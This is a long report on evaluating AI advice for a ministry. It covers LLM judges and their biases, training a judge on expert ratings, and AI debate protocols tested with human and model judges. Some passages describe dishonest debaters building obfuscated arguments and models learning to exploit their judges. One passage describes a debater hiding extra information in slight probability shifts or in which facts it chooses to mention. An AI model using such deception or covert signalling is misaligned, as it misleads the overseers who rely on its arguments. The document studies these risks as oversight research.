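A model can give different verdicts on the same text, so evaluators average several runs, preferably spread over several days. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran one case ten times with the model's randomness set to the minimum, and nine runs gave the same result. Six days later, three more runs all gave the opposite result.

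Averaging a judge's repeated votes reduces only the random part of its error. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something on real users. One judge's votes on the same test were so correlated that sixteen carried about as much information as two independent votes.

Repeating a comparison also can't reveal a preference for whichever answer comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, which made about 541,000 judgments. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, but the share of wins it gave to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Evaluators therefore run each comparison in both orders and usually count it as a tie if the judge picks a different answer when the order changes.

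Order effects were much worse in early studies of strategic advice. Anil Doshi and colleagues had AI models choose the more promising of two business models, using 60 generated by AI and 60 from competitions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice in both orders 80.9% of the time at best. With one prompt, Claude 2 did so only 42.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choices. Pooling verdicts across models, prompts and assigned roles produced scores that correlated with experts' scores at about 0.67. The models tested are now obsolete, so the study is mostly of historical interest. It also compared the models' verdicts with expert opinion rather than with whether the businesses succeeded.

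### Checking the judge against people

To test the judge, the ministry needs people to grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then has to measure how well their verdicts agree with the judge's. A simple percentage can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an official and a model each check 100 claims from old memos.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
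|---|---|---|
| Official: supported | 82 | 8 |
| Official: unsupported | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 claims, which sounds good. But each of them marked 90 claims as supported. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

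This low kappa reflects a real failure, since the model found only two of the ten unsupported claims. If both raters had marked half of the claims as unsupported, the same 84% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.68.

Norman and colleagues warn that judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot answers, have a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of the gap, because with three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie does much worse on kappa.

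The sample should resemble the work the judge will grade. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

The ministry should also repeat the check whenever it changes the rubric. In a sample of 30 judgments, Mohammadi and a model judge had a kappa of 0.89. Mohammadi then added a verdict for answers that were correct but included an unsupported claim, and kappa fell to 0.45 on a new sample. The new distinction was hard for people too, as Mohammadi attributed five of the twelve disagreements to human error on review.

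### When the judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the EuroExec answers with the same rubric, checklist and rankings as the experts. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the resulting rankings of the six models' answers matched.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
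|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Arnal and colleagues regard the judge's higher agreement as an artifact of exaggerated scores. The judge gave the best model, Fable 5, an average rubric score of 4.54 and the worst, Mistral Large, 2.72, a gap of 1.82 points. The experts' averages for the same models were 4.14 and 3.04, a gap of 1.10.

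However, Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't raise it. A simpler explanation is that the judge is less noisy than a single expert. The earlier model treats each expert's score as a shared part plus an independent error. Under that model, the correlation of about 0.52 between two experts' rubric scores means that one expert correlates with the shared part at √0.52 ≈ 0.72. The judge's tau of 0.48 with an expert corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, so the judge correlates with the shared part at about 0.68 / 0.72 ≈ 0.94. This estimate is rough, but the same model predicts a tau of 0.57 between the judge and the average of two experts, close to the measured 0.54.

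The judge may still have reached its 0.47 agreement with individual experts without reading each answer carefully. If it recognised the models' writing styles, it could have put Fable 5 near the top and Mistral Large near the bottom on almost every question. This would exaggerate the differences between their averages and often match the experts, who generally preferred Fable 5. Arnal and colleagues could test this by using one fixed ranking of the six models for every question. If that ranking agreed with the experts equally well, the judge's agreement would be weak evidence that it can assess a particular memo.

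The judge's exaggeration also matters when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. Mistral Large's average is just above EuroExec's pass mark of 3 when the experts do the scoring, but below it when the judge does. The ministry could use the judge to rank memos and a sample of expert scores to rescale the judge's scores. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may exaggerate less.

They also object that model judges miss the diversity of human opinion, and this objection is harder to dismiss. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners split two to one over how to mark some exam answers. Of 26 model judges, 22 sided with the two examiners and only one came close to the third, so anyone who consulted only the models would hardly have known about the dispute.

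### Style, length and other people's opinions

Lukassen and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant changes alter a judge's verdict. They gave each judge pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then changed one thing. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, minus the number that changed when the researchers sent the same pair again.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
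|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Answer order has little effect on the verdicts of newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but this isn't true of all recent models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Running both orders takes little compute, so it's still worth doing.

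Style still has a large effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Some of this drop may reflect good judgment, because both answers were correct and the better one was merely clearer, so making it sound furious may have made it worse. Judges also have good reason to distrust an invented citation, but that distrust raised accuracy from 67% to 89% when the citation was in the worse answer and lowered it to 31% when it was in the better one. A test that altered only the worse answers would have shown only the improvement.

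Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges, while Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges penalise padding. Both findings can be true, because longer answers often contain more information, and a reward for information could cancel out the penalty for padding. Rewriting every memo in the ministry's usual format, as for the expert panel, would also reduce the effect of style on a model judge.

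A claim that most people preferred the worse answer had little effect on the 2026 judges. Guerra and colleagues tested a related influence by showing judges what six named people believed about a question. Mistral-7B rated the same answer higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. These effects could cancel out in an average, so evaluators might miss them. Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate an answer before it sees other opinions, then recording whether its rating changes. This would also be sensible for a panel of model judges, although the judges in the experiment didn't see one another's scores.

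### Does a judge favour its own family?

A judge may be biased toward a memo written by a model from the same company. This bias is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. To address this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers in *Who Judges Matters*. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from a Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges in three other families. Across four families of older open-weight models, the advantage from having a same-family judge ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

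Familiarity may explain part of the bias. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that familiarity caused the bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies overstated how much judges favour their own answers. A model that answers a question badly is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to it, so it may pick its own bad answer because it can't tell which is better. The paper therefore compares how often judges favoured their own inferior answers with how often they favoured equally inferior answers by other models. On one test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it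 gave other models' inferior answers. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

Precise criteria seem to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on medical questions, but bias was relatively low on criteria easy to verify. The ministry should still use a judge from a different family than the model being evaluated, and preferably repeat the grading with a second judge. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own answers ten points higher than those of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Sonnet was stricter with both models, so Haiku's general leniency probably explains more of the change than self-preference.

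Using different model families won't remove the errors they share, so the ministry could supplement its human sample with the trusted examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, can also be used to train a judge of conceptual arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The judge reads a position and a critique, then assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 3 give a rating of 6.

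Training pushes the judge's probabilities towards a bell-shaped curve centred on the expert's rating. If training rewarded only the right average, the judge could rate a mediocre critique by splitting the probability evenly between the lowest and highest scores.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets five different ways. In every case, training made the judge better at ranking critiques it hadn't seen, and it closed about half of the gap with Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. The table covers the critiques in one test set that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower out of 1.

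| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But LMCA used model judges to filter its model-written critiques, so the bad ones in the dataset were partly those that tend to fool judges. The 29% and 10% also represent only about 17 and 4 critiques.

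The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge hadn't just memorised typical phrases from bad ones. It could still be relying on a superficial feature that rewording doesn't change, such as the order of a critique's points. Results on Mandarin translations were weaker, and on two of the five test sets the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. Longer training improved the Mandarin results on the one data split where the researchers tried it.

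The next step is to train a model to write arguments that this judge rates highly. The researchers expect the model to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, as happened with rubrics. The test critiques give little protection against this because nobody wrote them to fool this judge, while training would search for arguments that fool it.

### What agreement with people can certify

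High agreement with experts on a blind sample is a good reason to let the judge replace those experts on similar work, but it doesn't show that the judge can catch mistakes the experts miss. A judge that does catch them may get a lower agreement score, because it disagrees with the experts where they are wrong.

Suppose the ministry's experts read 100 arguments and call 60 of them sound, but 10 of those 60 contain a subtle error that every expert missed.

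| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the same ten errors | 100% | 1.0 |
| Catches all ten errors | 90% | 0.8 |
| Misses the ten errors and rejects ten sound arguments | 90% | 0.8 |

The best judge gets the same kappa as the worst judge, and a lower kappa than the judge that shares the experts' blind spot. Training on the experts' ratings would teach a judge to ignore the ten errors. This is a particular concern with LMCA because it relies heavily on one rater.

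Scoring a model judge by its agreement with human judges can penalise it for judging correctly. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided legal cases much as human judges did, except that they ignored a sympathetic factor that influenced the human judges but was legally irrelevant.

Model judges need checking against people or outcomes even when they agree with one another. In the A/B test study, kappa between judges that used different models or prompts was three to four times as high as kappa between any of them and the real results.

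The ministry could learn more by rechecking the cases where the judge and the experts disagree. Another expert would review both verdicts without knowing which came from the model, and the ministry would correct the human ratings where necessary. This would reveal errors that experts can recognise once someone points them out. But if the judge has learned to miss the same errors as the experts, the two will agree on those cases and the ministry won't recheck them.

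## Judging answers through debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them decides which one wins. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and a judge who misses a subtle error may still recognise it once a system points it out. The ministry's officials therefore wouldn't have to find the memo's weak points alone.

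### The protocol

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The basic game has five steps.

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example whichever system said the most useful true thing.
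5. One system's win counts as the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, because a system trained against strong opponents does best by opening with an answer it can defend.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's opinion, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change it again. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The transcript therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what a traveller might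 want to know. A debate about the ministry's memo would be just as narrow, so it couldn't replace the memo.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points to a small rectangle containing its green eye. Bob, who has to claim that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above and below the rectangle. Bob has to invent an explanation for each detail, so Alice needs to find only one that he can't explain, and she can reveal a single pixel to prove it. The honest player usually won informal versions of this game.

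Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Unlike policy advisers, though, the players could not lie about the evidence they presented. The researchers also worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A good rebuttal may not persuade an official who is already sure that public projects run over budget.

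### Why a short debate can settle a large question

Suppose the ministry wants to know how many of a million patient records contain an error, but an official has time to open only one. Alice says 31,000, with 15,000 in the first half of the records and 16,000 in the second. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single record, which the official opens. The official only has to add some figures and check one record, yet Alice could win only if her count for all million records was right. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

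They then prove a more general result. Let q be the question and H the quick procedure by which the judge decides whether the finished exchange supports Alice's answer. Alice can force a win if

there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a statement x₂ such that, for every reply y₂, … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = yes.

The judge alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser supplying evidence, the judge can answer questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check once the evidence is presented. With a debate whose length can grow with the question, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a game like Go is in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited.

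The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs on the small question left at the end. It also assumes that the original question has an answer that can be determined through such small steps. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the patient records example, Bob could choose the correct half only because he had already counted all the errors himself. Real debaters often know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

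### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions and describes remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. The remedy is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

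They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can find. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. Fast tests prove that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim both that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing where the factors lie. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof that the number isn't prime must contain a mistake somewhere.

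Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because the two arguments look so different. Their general method is more worrying. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, giving four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong, just as in an honest argument of the same size.

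Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that debate can show that an argument is sound only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. A ten-year cost model with a thousand assumptions could easily fail both conditions. A debater might know from past projects that the model's total is far too low and still be unable to say which assumption is wrong.

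### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob wins if Alice can't identify a probability that is wrong and say in which direction.

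In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance and say that they can't both be true. To beat him, Alice would have to know which side of X the factors lie on, and neither of them knows that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can still say which parts probably contain one, and the programmer then has to supply convincing tests.

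The paper proves that an honest prover can always win with a suitable argument, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing power. Suitable arguments have to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

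Many real arguments aren't stable. Suppose a case for building has twenty independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the whole case has an 82% chance, but at 95% per step that falls to 36%. Few people can tell 95% from 99% on a question about cloud prices. The protocol rejects such an argument even when it is correct, unless the prover can find a stable one for the same conclusion. This limitation seems acceptable for the ministry, which should be suspicious of a recommendation that depends on twenty delicate guesses anyway. The theorem is about idealised debaters, however, and doesn't show that training real models this way would work.

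### One adviser, one critic or a full debate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. The ministry is relying on consultancy when it has only the memo. It could also ask a second model for one critique of the memo, which takes much less work than a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared these options on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed and defended a solution. In the debates, a critic running on the same model decided whether it agreed and argued its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions,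 and the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had checked the solution itself.

| Debater | Judge | Improvement over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
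| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. Because neither condition held in those two pairings, the study can't show how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

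Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the three successful pairings the verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time. A second adviser arguing for its own solution didn't close the gap either, at least on the programming problems. So the ministry should probably commission one independent critique before paying for a full debate. It could first try this on memos about old projects, to see whether the critic spots overruns that officials miss and whether officials open the audits the critic cites.

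Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also expose hidden assumptions in research plans and other work that no computer can check, but they didn't test this.

Earlier studies disagreed about debate partly because they gave judges different information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage that contained the answer. Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. An official is closer to the first situation before reading the thirty audits and closer to the second afterward.

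### Human judges in the 2026 study

Carro and colleagues published the largest recent test of debate with human judges in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In each pair, one statement was true (for example, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s) and the other was false but plausible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. People recruited online picked a statement before and after reading the debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft exists.

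| What people read | People | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

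In the debate group, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). But 57.6% of the 92 people ended with the right answer, which isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The group started below 50%, so part of its gain came from people abandoning false statements that had looked plausible.

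The debate group's advantage over the single-adviser group is also uncertain. It finished nine percentage points ahead, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four with groups of this size. It also improved by 19 points more, which is less likely to be due to chance, but it had more room to improve. The researchers assigned the adviser the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so people who always believed it would have scored about 50%. A real adviser that usually argued for what it believed might do better. Still, people who heard from the single adviser became much more confident without becoming more accurate, which is a reason for caution for anyone who has read only the memo.

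Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their data don't show this. People in the third row answered one question before the debate and a different one after it, so the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% may only mean that the second questions were easier. The test of whether 58.4% beats guessing gave a p-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction it would be roughly 0.14, which is still weak evidence. Carro and colleagues also point out that this group scored almost the same as the one asked about the debated question. But the uncertainty about that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so there may have been no transfer at all. A control group that answered the second question without reading a debate would have shown whether the benefit carries over.

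Debate often didn't overcome strong prior beliefs. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with a false general belief, so most of them were still wrong. If an official has already decided that renting is reckless, a debate may not change their mind.

Pooling separate verdicts helped. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had judged the same debate, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving confident people more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Talking with other judges after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The ministry should therefore have several officials record their verdicts separately and count those verdicts, even if the officials discuss the debate afterwards.

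Results for model judges were mixed.

| Model judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so the debate could add little. To make room for improvement, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Under those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 52.3% to 50.8%. Some model judges did correct themselves, so the paper's title is a little too strong. All the models tested are also well behind the best models of December 2026.

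Debate may matter more in training than in judging a single memo. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In the first, Wells and colleagues trained debaters in front of a weaker model judge, which raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In the second, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward gaming compared with ordinary training on an AI grader's feedback.

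### Claims that people already dispute

A few studies have used more controversial topics. Carro and colleagues describe work by Rahman and colleagues (2025) in which debate helped human judges assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change, though less than it helped judges in Carro and colleagues' own study. People hold strong opinions on these claims, but the claims have a ground truth that reliable sources can establish, unlike the question of who should own a health service's machines.

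Shi and colleagues (2024), also summarised there, showed people debates between several AI-written characters on controversial issues. The debates didn't shift opinions more than ordinary search results did, though they gave some protection to readers especially prone to favouring their own side. Carro and colleagues (2025) also used subjective questions, but measured how persuasive debaters were when arguing for or against their own beliefs. They explain that researchers mostly avoid such questions because a change of mind on one "would not necessarily indicate improved judgment quality". So there is still no good evidence on whether debate improves decisions like the ministry's.

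The theory has the same gap. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer, which is meaningless when there is no true answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines how to show that a system trained by debate is safe. It avoids this problem by covering empirical and conceptual questions in AI research but excluding any that involve value judgements. Even then, it has to assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

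### What a win shows when nobody knows the answer

In the theorem of Irving and colleagues, the result of a perfect debate depends on the question and on H, the judge's way of deciding. When the question is how many patient records contain an error, every competent judge has the same H, since anyone can open a record and check. For the ministry's choice, H includes how much the judge cares about control over the records. If two officials differ on this, a perfect debate can produce a different answer for each, even though neither has made a mistake.

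At best, winning a debate on a conceptual question shows what a particular judge would think after hearing the best objections from both sides. This can be useful, because a minister's considered opinion is usually a better guide than a first reaction, and on a question of values it may be the most anyone can get. But the result depends as much on the judge as on the answer. When real debaters have only a few short turns, a win may show only that one side argued better.

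Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge can reward a debater who argues successfully that the question can't be settled. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge has to be fairly strict about accepting this argument, or both systems will learn to make it every time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges gave probabilities, so they could answer 50% after a confusing debate. Probabilities work for forecasts and facts, but for a value, such as what control over the records is worth, an official could write down a range before the debate and another after it.

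A debate can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants both to win and to convey something else. In their mathematical model, the debater shifts each reported probability slightly, within the margin that the rules allow. The shifts don't affect who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this tactic but not others. In a policy debate, a debater could convey something else more easily by choosing which facts to mention. A system arguing for renting could win fairly on cost while taking all its true examples from one cloud company's satisfied customers, which would leave the minister with a good impression of that company.

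### A debate about the memo

Suppose an official has one system argue for building and another for renting, with three statements each. Both have the thirty audits.

The system arguing for building opens with the memo's case that, with a 60% chance of staying within budget, building costs 28 million more than renting on average, and control over the records is worth that much. Its opponent replies that only four of the thirty projects built a computing centre and three of those went over budget, so the chance is closer to 25%. The first system concedes that 60% is too high, but says four projects are too few to support 25% and proposes 40%.

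The opponent then turns to control, arguing that if the ministry rents but keeps the encryption keys, the cloud company can't read the stored records. The first system answers that the company's machines still have to decrypt the records to analyse them. In the last statement of the debate, the opponent says that some chips keep data unreadable to the machines' owner even during analysis, and that a contract could require the company to give twelve months' notice before ending the service.

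The official could now declare a winner, but the choice would depend on how much that official values the extra control. Building costs 38 million more than renting if the chance of staying within budget is 40%, and 45.5 million more if it is 25%. An official who values the control at 20 million would declare renting the winner, and one who values it at 60 million would declare building the winner. If the official values it at 42 million, the result depends on which probability is right. A fuller record would be more useful to the minister than a verdict alone.

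| What to record | Entry from this debate | What the ministry can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Points that both sides accept | The memo's 60% is too high | Correct the memo, after checking the audits |
| Disagreements about facts | Whether the chance of staying within budget is 25% or 40% | Read the four relevant audits closely and look for similar projects abroad |
| Points the official couldn't judge | Whether the cloud company could read records during analysis | Ask an independent security engineer |
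| Objections that nobody answered | A contract could require twelve months' notice | Repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed |
| Disagreements about values | How much the extra control is worth, if it costs 38 to 45.5 million | Leave this to the minister |

The unanswered objection is weak evidence against building. The system arguing for building had no statements left when its opponent mentioned a notice period, so it may have had a good reply. Carro and colleagues had both sides write each round at the same time, which removes the second speaker's advantage, but neither side can answer a point first made in the last round. If the objection is still unanswered after a second debate, the official could have experts rate how much it weakens the case for building, as Cooper and colleagues do for single arguments.

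The points both sides accept also need checking, because neither system will point out a mistake they share. For example, both accepted the memo's 70% chance that rental prices halve, and the whole cost comparison depends on that estimate.

The official had assigned one system to argue for building and the other for renting, so neither mentioned the weather service's half-empty computing centre. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, each system chooses its own answer, so either could have proposed sharing that centre. It would have had good reason to if it expected the official to prefer sharing to both building and renting.

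## Testing a method against gaming and against models that surpass the evaluators

The ministry could now have a panel's ratings, a rubric score, a model judge's verdict and the record of a debate for the same memo. If these disagree, officials need to know which methods to trust. They can find out by testing each method on work whose quality they already know, then making that work harder to judge.

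| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes | Score old plans, or moves in a simulation, without telling the evaluators how they turned out | The ranking doesn't match the results |
| Planted errors | Put known errors into good analyses and mix them with untouched copies | Evaluators miss many errors, or object to the untouched copies just as often |
| Selection for the score | Choose or train memos for a high score and watch an independent measure of quality | The score keeps rising after quality has stalled or fallen |
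| A wider capability gap | Repeat the evaluation with weaker evaluators or stronger models, while experts check the results | Accuracy falls as the gap grows |

### Hiding outcomes that officials already know

The thirty audits make a small test set. Officials would remove the names and dates from the original project plans and have evaluators score the plans. Eighteen projects stayed within budget and twelve didn't, which gives 18 × 12 = 216 pairs of one success and one failure. Suppose the method gives the successful project the higher score in 150 pairs, or 69%. Guessing would get 50%, but with so few projects the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the ministry could hardly tell this method from a useless one.

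Business simulations can produce many more outcomes, and much faster. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a popular business school exercise. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years and divides a small research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new technology that may take years to pay off. The player also sets prices and forecasts sales, and the company fires players who miss their forecasts badly or keep losing money.

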